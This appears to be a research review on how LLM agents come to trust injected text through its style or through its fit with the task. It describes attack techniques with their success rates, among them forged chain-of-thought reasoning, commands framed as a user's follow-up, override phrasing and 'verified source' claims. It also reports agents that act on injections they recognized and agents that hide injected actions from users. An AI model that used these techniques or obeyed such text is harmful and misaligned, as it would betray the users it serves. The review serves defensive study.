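# Why LLM agents trust injected text for its form or its coherence

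## Injected content and the two ways it gains trust

A large language model (LLM) agent carries out a user's task by calling tools and reading their results in a loop. The tools fetch web pages, emails, files and database records, many of them written by people other than the user. *Injected content* is text that an outsider places in this material to change what the agent does or believes. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OWASP Foundation, a software security non-profit, put prompt injection first on its list of risks for LLM applications in both 2025 and 2026.

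*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Suppose a finance clerk has told an agent that can make payments to go through the inbox and handle the open refund requests. A careful colleague would check who sent the email and whether the approval exists. The agent may trust the email on weaker evidence, because it looks like an official notice or because it fits the agent's task.

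### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. This text becomes a sequence of tokens, which are integers that index entries in the model's vocabulary. The model then produces new tokens, which form either a final message to the user, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

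In the refund case, the model might call the email tool on the first pass. The harness appends the messages the tool returns, and on the second pass the model processes the clerk's request and the stranger's email in one sequence. The model can request a payment with another tool call. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so the email stays in the prompt for later steps until the conversation grows so long that the harness replaces it with a shorter version.

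### Roles, role tags and the instruction hierarchy

The harness keeps the speakers apart by labeling each stretch of text with a *role tag*, a special marker that assigns the text to a speaker, or *role*. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) distinguish five roles in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*.

| Role | In the refund case | Intended authority |
|---|---|---|
| System | The developer's instructions for an expenses assistant | Highest |
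| User | The clerk's request to deal with open refunds | Below system |
| Reasoning | The model's own working notes on each request | The model should trust them and act on them |
| Assistant | The model's replies and tool calls | The model should treat them as its own output and continue |
| Tool | The text of the email | Should inform the model, never command it |

The *instruction hierarchy* is the rule that system instructions outrank the user's, which outrank anything in third-party content. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed it in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) because models often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's instructions. They compared such a model to a computer that runs every instruction with the operating system's full privileges.

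They taught the rule with two kinds of training example. When instructions agreed with the higher levels of the hierarchy, they split a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across different levels and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole. When instructions conflicted with the higher levels, they trained the model to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranking text. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, they reported a 63% improvement in defense against attempts to extract the system prompt. Robustness to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training, rose by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests.

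*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the scheme from three levels to five. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points to a second reason that models trust text in privileged roles, which is that much of their training data consists of conversations in which the model follows most of that text. Correct labeling is therefore a security requirement, because if the harness puts an outsider's words under a privileged tag, the model will give them more weight, as it was trained to.

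Even with correct labels, the rule works only if the model relies on the tags, and Ye and colleagues found that models tend to rely on style instead, a failure they call role confusion. The rule also gives little guidance on text that doesn't conflict with higher-ranking instructions. Wallace and colleagues say a model should follow a website's "click here" link when it leads to the sports score the user asked for, and they warn that a model that never followed lower-ranking text would lose much of its ability to follow instructions. Yet in their training data, they treated every instruction found while browsing or using tools as one to ignore. The clerk's agent can't ignore all such instructions, because its task is to act on emailed requests.

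### Indirect prompt injection

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) introduced *indirect prompt injection*, an attack in which injected content carries an instruction, stated or implied, that the user never gave. Early work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In an indirect attack, the attacker needs no access to the model or the conversation. The injected content can arrive in a web page that a search retrieves, an email to an assistant that reads the inbox, or text that a user copies and pastes without noticing what it contains. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications. They argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so processing a retrieved page is close to running untrusted code.

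Other definitions are based on authority. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines injected instructions as those that influence an agent beyond the authority of the surrounding content. A seller may publish a product page for agents to read, but that gives the seller no right to direct somebody else's agent. The agent's advice can stay relevant, factual and within its permissions while serving the seller's aim. This definition is useful because it covers injections that don't look like obviously foreign commands.

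*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) likewise treats the attack as a bypass of authorization, in which the agent uses the user's authority to act on text that came in as data, and the damage grows with what the agent is allowed to do at that moment. An agent that can only draft a reply to the refund email poses a smaller risk than one that can make payments.

Agents give some text in their context more weight than other text, so the same work's claim that a model treats all of it as equally authoritative, whatever its origin, is too strong. Guo and colleagues placed the same unsafe instruction, word for word, in different files of a code repository. An agent running on GPT-5.4 followed it 2.6 times as often on average in documentation files as in code or data files. The features that give text this extra weight are often ones that an outsider can supply.

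### Surface-form trust and coherence-based legitimation

*Surface-form trust* means giving text authority because of its style, wording, format or location rather than its verified origin. In the refund case, the sender could copy the layout of the company's expense notices, add a reference number and write in the flat tone of an automated approval. Anyone who has seen a genuine notice can produce these features. A researcher could test whether they matter by rewriting the request as a casual note with the same content. If the agent pays when it receives the notice but ignores the note, it trusted the notice because of its form.

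*Coherence-based legitimation* means accepting an instruction or claim because it fits the task or agrees with other text in the context. The email can be plainly worded, since the clerk asked the agent to handle refunds and the email contains a refund request. A calendar entry might mention the trip, and another email might thank the department head for approving it. Each piece makes the next more plausible, though the same outsider may have written several of them. The test for this kind of legitimation keeps the wording the same and changes the context. If the clerk had asked for a summary of a supplier contract, a refund request in the contract file would have had no connection with the task.

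An injected message can gain trust through both its form and its coherence, but a defense against one does not necessarily work against the other. For example, software that removes forged headers leaves a plausible request in place.

Both names are descriptive labels rather than established technical terms. Researchers have studied these effects under other names, which match only loosely. Role confusion covers text that imitates a speaker. Guo and colleagues use *trust region effect* for the uneven trust that agents place in different parts of their environment. These two effects belong mainly under surface-form trust. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyze *contextual manipulation* using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges information flows by the norms of their setting. It includes false claims of approval and appeals to the user's interests, but also forged system labels,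 so it spans both weaknesses.

The refund email is a hard case because its central sentence is sometimes true. Department heads do approve refunds, and staff do report those approvals by email. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that the test is whether the required person approved the request, and that a defense that cuts the agent off from all outside content will make it ignore genuine approvals as well. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) give a similar case in *The Devil is in the Context*, where a document contains an instruction to send the completed report to an address. The instruction is material to report if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

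The agent cannot separate these cases by inspecting the sentence alone. It needs to know its *delegation*, which is what the user has authorized it to do. It also needs *provenance*, a record of where a piece of text came from, kept independently of any claims in the text. For the refund, the agent would use delegation to determine whether it may pay at all, and provenance to determine whether the message came from someone entitled to report an approval. A trusted colleague can still be mistaken, so the approval itself may need checking.

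### Obeying an instruction and believing a claim

The refund email contains an instruction (pay this refund) and a claim (the department head has approved it). An agent obeys the instruction if it makes the payment because of the email. It believes the claim if it treats the approval as a fact in later steps. "Obeys" and "believes" here describe only the agent's behavior.

The difference matters most if the clerk asked the agent to pay every approved refund. The email then only has to state that the refund was approved, without giving any instruction. An agent that believes the statement will pay the refund while doing exactly what the clerk asked. This doesn't violate the instruction hierarchy, because nothing in the email conflicts with the clerk's request. The agent's mistake is treating an unchecked statement as an established fact.

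*Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) makes this separation explicit by distinguishing a claim of authorization from its *verification status*, which shows whether anyone has checked the claim. An agent should act differently on "the department head approved this" than on "the email states that the department head approved this, and nobody has confirmed it." If it reports the first when it has evidence only for the second, it can also mislead the clerk, even without making a payment. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues had already listed manipulated content as a danger, including false summaries of documents and searches that hide particular sources.

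### How researchers measure success

The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. An attack succeeds only if the agent both encounters the injected content and acts on it. Suppose researchers run the refund test 100 times, and the agent opens the email in 40 runs and pays in 20 of those. The attack success rate is 20%, while the *conditional* attack success rate, which counts only attempts in which the agent read the injected content, is 50%.

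The first figure, the unconditional rate, is the relevant one for an organization that wants to know its exposure. The second, the conditional rate, is a better measure of trust, because an agent cannot trust or distrust an email it never opened. Guo and colleagues report the conditional rate for this reason. In their tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened two documentation files in under 5% of its coding runs, against 77–88% for code and data files. An unconditional rate would have made the documentation look safe merely because the agent seldom read it. However, the conditional rate for those two files rests on very few cases.

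Rates from different test suites do not support a ranking of agents or defenses. To begin with, success can mean different things. In one suite the agent must upload a file; for Wang and colleagues, a simulated user must approve the product that the attacker chose. The attacks differ as well. Chang and colleagues classify injections along nine dimensions:

- whether the system trusts the source;
- whether the attack comes in one piece or several;
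- whether the user can see it;
- whether a person could understand it without decoding;
- whether it waits for a condition;
- whether it changes the agent's stored state;
- whether it stays on the topic of the task;
- whether it changes the agent's choice of actions or only their content;
- whether it lets the original task succeed.

Under this scheme, most attacks in the nine benchmarks examined were visible, readable, unconditional, in one piece and without lasting effect on the agent. Even combined, the benchmarks had no test for 13% of the possible pairings of categories. A large collection can also have narrow coverage. LLMail-Inject, for example, holds 208,095 attack samples built around four scenarios. A low attack success rate on such a suite may be weak evidence that an agent would resist an injection that stays on topic and reads like ordinary business.

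In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks to check whether the benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings show no agreement and 1 when they agree completely. W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), so they found no evidence of a shared ranking. The benchmarks covered harmful user requests and misaligned goals as well as indirect injection, and a model may handle one of these better than another, so the result is more a reason to distrust a general safety score than a direct test of injection benchmarks. Evidence about why injections succeed has to come from comparisons within a single experiment that changes an injection's form, place or surroundings and keeps the agent and the attacker's goal the same.

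## How a model infers who is speaking from the style of the text

An agent that pays the stranger's refund may have treated the email's words as the clerk's, or it may have recognized them as tool output and acted on them anyway. The payment is the same either way, so researchers can't tell from behavior alone which failure occurred. Ye and colleagues examined the models' internal states and concluded that the cause is role confusion, in which a model gives text a trusted speaker's authority when the text sounds like that speaker. They say a model "perceives" a role when a measurable pattern in its internal states matches that role.

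### The role probe

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a *hidden state* for every token, a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read some property from these numbers. Ye and colleagues trained probes to read a token's role at each layer they studied.

Ordinary conversations would have been poor training data for the probe because their tags and style are correlated. Text in user tags tends to be questions and requests, while text in reasoning tags tends to read like working notes. A probe could reach high accuracy on such data just by recognizing questions, so researchers could not tell from its accuracy whether the tags had any effect.

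To avoid this, the researchers held the content constant. For each model, they took 250 passages of ordinary web text and made five copies of each, putting a different role's tags around each copy: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Since the copies contain the same words, the probe can tell them apart only by how the tags affect the hidden states of those words. The researchers left the tag tokens out of the training data. They also added random filler text where a model's format would otherwise have put one role later in the sequence than another.

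The probe gives each role a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, and converts the five scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Let h_t be the hidden state of token t, and let CoT stand for chain of thought, the model's step-by-step reasoning. Then

CoTness(t) = P(CoT | h_t)

is the probability, according to the probe, that the token belongs to the model's own reasoning. Userness, Assistantness, Toolness and Systemness are the corresponding probabilities for the other roles, and the score of a passage is the average over its tokens. Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it was accurate on new web text and could also identify the roles in real conversations, although its training data contained none.

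### When style and tags disagree

The first test used a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, against 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the assistant's replies. When the researchers removed every tag, the reasoning still averaged 83%, which suggests that the probe had learned to detect more than the effect of tags. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, as if a user had typed all of it, the reasoning scored 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness.

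The probe could not use style as a clue during training, so its response to style must come from the model. Ye and colleagues infer that text that sounds like reasoning moves the model's hidden state in the same direction as a reasoning tag does, and that style moves it further than the tag when the two conflict.

Another version of the test, run on four models with 200 real conversations, put user-style text inside tool tags. An agent encounters the same combination when it reads a web page that contains a command.

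| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

If the tags determined which role the model assigned to the text, the third column would be near zero and the fourth near 100%. The effect of style was even stronger for assistant-style text, which scored 85–98% Assistantness inside tool tags. The pattern was similar from early to late layers. Position in the prompt can also outweigh a tag. In gpt-oss-20b, Systemness depended mostly on how early the text appeared.

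Ye and colleagues conclude that "the boundary does not exist in latent space", meaning the space of hidden states. Their data support a weaker claim. The tool tags lowered Userness by 3 to 12 percentage points and raised Toolness in every model, so they had some effect on the hidden states. A low Toolness score also doesn't prove that the model has no record of the tag. The probe learned from text whose style never conflicted with its tags, so it may rely on a signal that style can override, while a clearer record of the tag exists elsewhere in the hidden state. A researcher could look for such a record by training a probe on text whose style and tags vary independently.

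### Forged reasoning

The reasoning role is attractive to attackers because developers train models to act on their own conclusions. Ye and colleagues exploit this in an attack they call CoT Forgery. A second language model writes a short passage that imitates the target model's reasoning and concludes that a forbidden request is acceptable.

They first added these passages to 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark. This raised the attack success rate from at most 4% to over 80% for gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini, and to between 17% and 52% for three GPT-5 models. The user is the attacker in this test, so it is not an indirect injection.

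In a second test, closer to the refund case, an agent had to summarize a Wikipedia page in which the researchers had hidden a command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone worked in 0–2% of attempts, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it worked in 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to 56–70% across the models.

These results don't show whether the forged passage works because of its argument or its style, so the researchers changed each separately in the StrongREJECT test. When they replaced the plausible justifications with absurd ones, such as a rule that depends on the user's clothes, the success rate fell only from 63% to 60%. When they had the second model rewrite the passages in normal prose while keeping the argument, it fell from 61% to 10%.

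On gpt-oss-20b they also removed individual features of the style:

| Change to the forged passage | CoTness | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Replace first-person plural pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| Replace the most typical two-word phrase | 65% | 42% |
| Replace the five most typical two-word phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Turn clipped fragments into full sentences | 42% | 26% |
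| Remove the whole style | 20% | 10% |

Sentence structure mattered most, but a single common phrase accounted for a drop of 19 points. The probe was sensitive even to spacing. In this model's format, reasoning begins directly after a tag, so its first word has no space before it. The word "The" raised CoTness strongly only when it had no leading space.

The unaltered forgeries also scored higher on CoTness than the model's genuine reasoning, averaging 79% against 68% across the StrongREJECT requests. After the full rewrite, the forgeries' average fell to 29% in this larger analysis, and they scored 63% on Userness, the score for their correct role.

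### Injected commands that register as the user's

Forged reasoning is an unusual attack. More often, an attacker puts a command in a tool result and hopes that the agent will treat it as the user's. Users have no uniform style that a researcher could strip away, so Ye and colleagues kept one command fixed, an instruction to upload a file of secrets, and wrote 212 different frames of text around it. Some frames stated in plain words who was speaking, some used the message headers of other models, some varied the format of such headers, and 30 gave no sign of a speaker.

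The researchers measured Userness only on the words of the command, which were the same every time. Frames that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the set, but they took every place in the top 5% for Userness. An unsupported statement about the speaker had therefore changed the internal representation of the words that followed it. (The effect of such claims on behavior is a subject of the next section.)

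They then sampled 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, each combining a frame with one of ten Wikipedia pages. The agent uploaded the file in 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest Userness. The rate rose almost steadily across the groups and reached 70% in the highest.

To check whether Userness merely reflected the frame's claim about who was speaking, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a model that predicts the odds of success, with both Userness and the declared role as inputs. Userness, scored from 0 to 1, still predicted success, with a coefficient of 6.01 and a standard error of 1.30. Each additional 10 percentage points of Userness multiplied the odds of a successful attack by about 1.8. Declaring that the user was speaking had a separate effect, so the Userness score doesn't capture everything that made these frames work.

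### Which of these results are causal

The argument has three parts: style changes the internal role, style changes how often an attack succeeds, and the internal role is why the attack succeeds. Ye and colleagues established the first two experimentally by changing the style of the forged passages, which lowered both CoTness and the success rate.

Their evidence for the last link is correlational, so style could affect both measures separately. For instance, clipped notes that discuss a policy may be rare in safety training examples, which would make the model more likely to comply for reasons unrelated to who it thinks is speaking. Ye and colleagues also report that success rose from 9% to 90% as CoTness increased across 626 attempts, but half of those attempts used the original forgeries and half used the rewritten ones, so much of that rise may reflect the same difference between 61%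 and 10%. The 1,000 agent attempts are better evidence because the command never changed, though a frame that raises Userness could also make the command more noticeable or easier to separate from the page.

The headline figures are less clean evidence than they appear, because the rewriting may have changed more than style. The second model was told to remove unusual syntax, repetition and terminology while keeping the content the same. Repetition can add emphasis, and specialist terms can make a rule sound official, so removing them may have weakened the argument. The table of individual features reduces this worry, because replacing one phrase had a large effect even though it hardly alters an argument. A paraphrase that changes the wording but keeps the reasoning style would be a useful further control. If success stayed high, rewriting alone could not explain the drop.

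Gupta and Tembey (2026), of the security firm Operant AI, provide a partial check from outside the original team in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*. They adapted the role probe to two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and ran 2,000 injections on each. They measured how closely the injected text resembled system text, whereas the original agent test measured Userness. They evaluated the probe by AUROC, which here is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt; 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Qwen, the probe reached 0.822 for attacks that succeeded and 0.631 for attacks that failed. On Gemma, it reached 0.802 and 0.757.

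Successful injections thus looked more like privileged text, as role confusion predicts, although the difference was small on Gemma. Measuring how far the model's attention shifted away from the user's instruction worked better, scoring 0.949 and 0.887 for successful attacks. The attention shift may result from role confusion or be a separate cause of the same failure, and these correlations are consistent with both.

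The choice of models limits the claim further. A probe needs access to hidden states, so Ye and colleagues could apply it only to models with published weights. The four they probed have between 20 and 120 billion parameters. The experiments that connect probe scores to attacks ran only on gpt-oss-20b, which was also the only model in the agent test that often followed the ordinary injections. Forged reasoning also worked on closed models, and on three further models from other developers at rates of 74–92%. That shows the weakness is widespread, but attack rates can't confirm that its internal cause is the same across models, and a larger model might represent the tags more reliably.

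### Perceiving a role or memorizing an attack

Role confusion concerns agents that fail, but Ye and colleagues also offer two explanations for why an agent succeeds in ignoring an injection. Under *role perception*, the agent recognizes the web page as tool output and treats its commands as data, however an attacker words them. Under *attack memorization*, the agent refuses a request for a file of secrets because it has learned that such requests are a common attack. Either kind of agent would do well on a benchmark of familiar attacks, but only role perception should protect an agent against an attack that looks new.

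They conclude that current models mostly memorize, because models with nearly perfect benchmark scores fail when people adapt their attacks, and forged reasoning defeated models that had resisted earlier jailbreaks. They expect developers to train models to detect forged reasoning too, but argue that this would not fix the underlying weakness.

Memorization also has drawbacks. A model that learns to discount reasoning-style text can't reliably exempt its own reasoning, so it must either check its own conclusions or rely on them less. Similarly, a model that treats every upload of a sensitive file as suspicious will be less likely to carry one out when the user wants it. In effect, the model's judgment about which requests are acceptable replaces the user's authority to make them.

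The argument is persuasive about the drawbacks, but it considers only two explanations when there are others. An agent can also reject a command because it is harmful or unrelated to the task, without identifying the speaker or having seen a similar attack. In one transcript from Ye and colleagues, the agent first noted that uploading secrets was not allowed, but then followed the forged reasoning. Its objection looks like a judgment about the action, and without the forgery it might have been enough to stop the upload.

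The probes show that style can override tags, but not that a model refuses because it has memorized the attack. A direct test would compare familiar and unfamiliar attacks with equal Userness scores. If the model resisted only the familiar ones, memorization would be the better explanation.

Role perception protects against text that poses as a command from the user. It protects less against false statements of fact, such as the refund email's claim of approval, because an agent can believe the claim even when it correctly identifies the email as tool output.

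### Information that a model holds but does not use

Other probe studies have found a usable distinction between instructions and data in models' hidden states, sometimes in models that go on to do the wrong thing. This suggests that role confusion is not the whole explanation.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, placed the same command in two kinds of user message, either a request to carry out the command or a request to summarize a note that contained it. They also varied whether the command had quotation marks. In the strictest test, they trained a probe to distinguish these two roles on data in which the quotation marks went with one role, then tested it on data in which they went with the other. A probe that relied on the quotation marks would have failed. Their probe reached an AUROC of 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B, while a classifier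 that used only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.508.

These models evidently represented whether the user wanted the command carried out. This is compatible with role confusion, because the two studies use "role" differently. Yu and colleagues use it for the status that the user's request gives to the command, which is close to delegation. Ye and colleagues use it for the speaker whom a tag identifies. No text in the summary test was written to look as if it came from someone else, so the result doesn't show that the models would still make the distinction if it were.

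Yu and colleagues also tried to change behavior by editing the hidden states. They derived a "role direction" from the average difference between instructions and data. They took two prompts, one asking for the weather and one for a calculation. In one prompt's hidden state, they replaced the part that lay along this direction with the corresponding part from the other prompt. In layers 8 to 16 of Qwen-2.5-7B, this never changed which tool the model chose. In layers 18 to 22, it changed 82–98% of choices, while replacing everything except that part changed only 4–7%. The two prompts required different tools but had the same authority, so the experiment shows that tool choice is sensitive to this direction, not that authority determines the choice.

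Another of their tests comes closer to supplying the missing step in the argument for role confusion. They kept the text the same and shifted the model's hidden states away from the "instruction" end of the role direction. On a controlled set of attacks, the success rate fell from 46% to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on harmless tasks. Only the internal state differed, so this is causal evidence, though for a 7-billion-parameter model and for a role that depends on the user's request.

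Other evidence suggests that a model can detect an injection and still fail to resist it. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an agent has just encountered an injection. According to Gupta and Tembey, that work examined 634 Qwen3-8B turns in which the probe correctly flagged an injection. In 47.0% of them, the model explicitly recognized the risk but still took an action that didn't defend against it.

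Conflicts between system and user instructions show a similar gap. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to answer in JSON (a structured data format) or in plain prose, with one in the system prompt and the other in the user message. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of these conflicts. Yet a probe on its hidden states predicted which instruction it would follow with 97% balanced accuracy, a measure that gives both outcomes equal weight. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts reached 80%.

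The probe predicted the outcome, but that doesn't show that the model had correctly represented who was in charge. As the researchers acknowledge, a model that sometimes follows one side and sometimes the other must represent the difference somewhere.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also tried to steer the model by adding a vector, which is a chosen list of numbers, to its hidden states while it worked. On four of the conflicts, they averaged the directions found by four separate probes and added the result at one layer. This raised compliance with the system from 13.2% to 53.0% of coherent answers, but the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it to only 15.6%. A direction can therefore distinguish two outcomes accurately but have little effect on behavior, and the same caution applies to CoTness and Userness.

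The behavioral results also qualify the claim that tags provide no boundary. As a baseline, the researchers placed both instructions in the user's message and recorded how often the model followed the first one. Moving that instruction into the system role raised compliance with it by 45 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B but lowered it by 29 points in Llama-3.1-8B. Within the Gemma 4 family, the change rose with model size, from −3 points in the smallest model tested to +19 and then +45. Some models therefore give the system label considerable weight, but these tests concerned formatting and style, and no outsider was imitating anyone. They don't show whether larger models would give a tool label as much weight when a web page is written in the user's voice.

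### Steering how much the model trusts a source

Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMI*, approached the problem through trust instead of roles. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, and in their experiments a model shows it by acting on a claim it can't check. They had Claude Opus 5 write 2,000 conversations, each with two helpful endings. In one scenario, a user says a backup has finished and asks for help with the next step. The trusting ending relies on that claim, while the distrustful one helps without relying on it.

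From these pairs they learned a steering vector for every layer, leaving the model's weights unchanged. At layer ℓ, the intervention is

h_ℓ ← h_ℓ + α v_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the hidden state, v_ℓ is the learned vector and α sets the strength. Positive values of α make a trusting answer more likely, and negative values make a distrustful one more likely. The method worked in both directions on new conversations with six models.

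The researchers then tested the vectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does harmless office tasks and encounters injections in its tool results. All six models became harder to attack. With α at −2, the attack success rate fell from 33.6% to 7.1% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 14.3% to 1.1% for Qwen3.5-9B.

The protection depended on where the researchers applied the vector. When they steered only the user's messages, attack success did not fall, and for Qwen3.5-9B it rose to 21.2%. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that a model that relies less on the user may rely more on the tool output. A general increase in caution would not easily explain this pattern. The vector also does not seem to work simply by making the model refuse more, since it was almost perpendicular to the direction that earlier work linked to refusal.

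This is stronger causal evidence than a correlation with Userness, because the injected words stayed the same while the internal state changed. But it supports a different claim, because the vectors came from conversations about whether to rely on a user's statement, and none of the training examples involved confusion about who was speaking. The model may still have represented an injected command as the user's but acted on it less. Applying role probes to the steered models would show whether Userness had also fallen.

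Raising trust also had a small and uneven effect. Qwen3.5-27B became more vulnerable at α = +1, with a rate of 42.0%, but the rate fell back to 37.4% at +2. The rate for Qwen3.5-9B dropped to 9.3% at +2, below the unsteered level. The rates should have kept rising if the vector controlled only trust in tool output, and Lasnier and colleagues acknowledge that it may also capture related features, such as doubt.

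Strong distrust can also reduce an agent's usefulness. At α = −2, OLMo-3.1-32B completed 21.5% of the AgentDojo tasks that contained no injection, down from 32.3%. Weaker steering reduced most models' usefulness only slightly. Lasnier and colleagues propose setting trust separately for each source, for example high for a verified user and low for web content. The model would then get the distinction between speakers from the software instead of having to infer it from style. It would still have to tell speakers apart within a single source, because a lower setting for email would weaken the influence of both forged and genuine refund approvals.

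## Wording that claims authority

An outsider chooses every word of the injected content, though they can't set a role tag or edit an agent's hidden states. The refund email could carry the clerk's name, cite the expenses policy, describe the approval as verified or give a reason for the payment, but none of these details is evidence of who wrote it.

### Text presented as coming from the user

Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, studied injections that an agent carries out without mentioning them in its final reply. One part of their attack presents the injected request as a follow-up from the user. When they removed only that part, the attack success rate on LLaMA-3.3-70B fell from 32.46% to 21.92% across 949 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's task in AgentDojo. About a third of the successes therefore depended on a false statement about who was speaking. This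 fits the role-probe finding that a command registers as more user-like when the surrounding text attributes it to the user.

Lee and colleagues also ran several older attacks on four models without any defense:

| Model | Bare request | Command to ignore earlier instructions | Message presented as the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.06% | 2.95% | 37.62% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 3.90% | 9.06% | 22.02% |
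| GPT-4o-mini | 3.48% | 4.00% | 19.60% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2.74% | 2.95% | 41.83% |

These gaps are larger than the effect of the user's name. The messages in the last column also explain how the request fits the user's original task, and similar wording raised the success rate of bare requests to 17–25%. The removal test is better evidence, although it covers only one model.

### Citing a verified source

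In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) tested claims instead of commands. They gave models trivia questions with two possible answers and added a note endorsing the wrong one. They kept the question and the wrong answer fixed and varied the note's wording. In the weakest version, one source suggested what the answer might be. A firmer version called the answer "strongly suggested" without naming a source, and the strongest attributed it to "the verified source".

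All five open-weight models in this test gave the wrong answer least often after the hedged note and most often after the verified-source note. For Gemma-4-26B-A4B, most of the increase came when the note claimed a verified or authoritative source. The model answered wrongly 10% of the time with no note, about 13% with the hedged wording and 21% with the assertive wording, but 66% and 67% with the two versions that claimed such a source.

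The notes differed in confidence as well as source, since "might be" is weaker than "is". Confidence alone seems unlikely to explain the result, because the assertive note was also confident and had a much smaller effect on Gemma. The effect apparently came from the word "verified" and the mention of a source, although the note included no details of what the source was or who had checked it. An attacker can add such a phrase to any false statement.

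Because models know different amounts of trivia, Kumar and Chopra then counted only the questions each model had answered correctly without a note. The table shows how many of these answers changed to the wrong answer after the verified-source note. It also compares the note's effect with that of a user who claims to be an expert and endorses the same wrong answer.

| Model | Correct answers that flipped | User's effect relative to the source's |
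|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | About 1% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 82.9% | 75% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82.8% | Similar |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% | 26% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 62.9% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.9% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | None |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% | Neither had an effect |

Given the same prompts, Gemini-3.1-Pro almost never changed a correct answer, so this kind of deference is not inevitable in language models. Its weights are closed, so outside researchers can't examine its hidden states to find out why.

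### Deferring to a source and agreeing with a user

Developers train models against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user asserts. The results for GPT-5.4 suggest that this training may not carry over to claims from sources. The model's rate of wrong answers rose by 34.5 percentage points after the verified-source note but fell by 3.1 points after the user's claim.

That comparison was imperfect because the user was only "pretty sure" while the source was verified, and the two statements appeared at different points in the prompt. So Kumar and Chopra ran a stricter version that identified the speaker as either a verified expert source or the user, then quoted the same claim in the same words. The models still favored the source, by 20 percentage points for Qwen3.5, 34 for OLMo-3.1 and 50 for GPT-OSS. Part of this gap may come from the words "verified expert", since the user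 in this version had no stated expertise.

They also looked for a difference inside the models by calculating the average change each kind of cue made to the hidden states, then removing that direction while the model answered. In Qwen3.5, removing the source direction reduced agreement with a wrong source by 69.6 points and with a wrong user by 16.8 points. Removing the user direction reduced agreement with a wrong source by 10.8 points and with a wrong user by 41.6 points. GPT-OSS showed the same pattern.

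The separation was only partial in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user by 37.2 points, slightly more than removing the user direction did. In OLMo-2, removing an unrelated control direction had as large an effect on agreement with the source, so Kumar and Chopra drew no causal conclusion from that model. The source and user directions were nearly parallel in every model they compared. Kumar and Chopra suggest that a large shared component represents that somebody has endorsed the answer, while a small remainder depends on who did, but they did not isolate these components.

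Agents usually encounter such claims in retrieved text. Moving the verified-source wording into a block marked as a retrieved document reduced its influence, but the effect was still large. The rate of wrong answers dropped from 84.9% to 41.0% for Qwen3.5 and from 98.4% to 70.3% for GPT-OSS. None of these tests involved an agent taking an action, so they bear most directly on claims such as the refund email's approval.

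### Credentials and majorities

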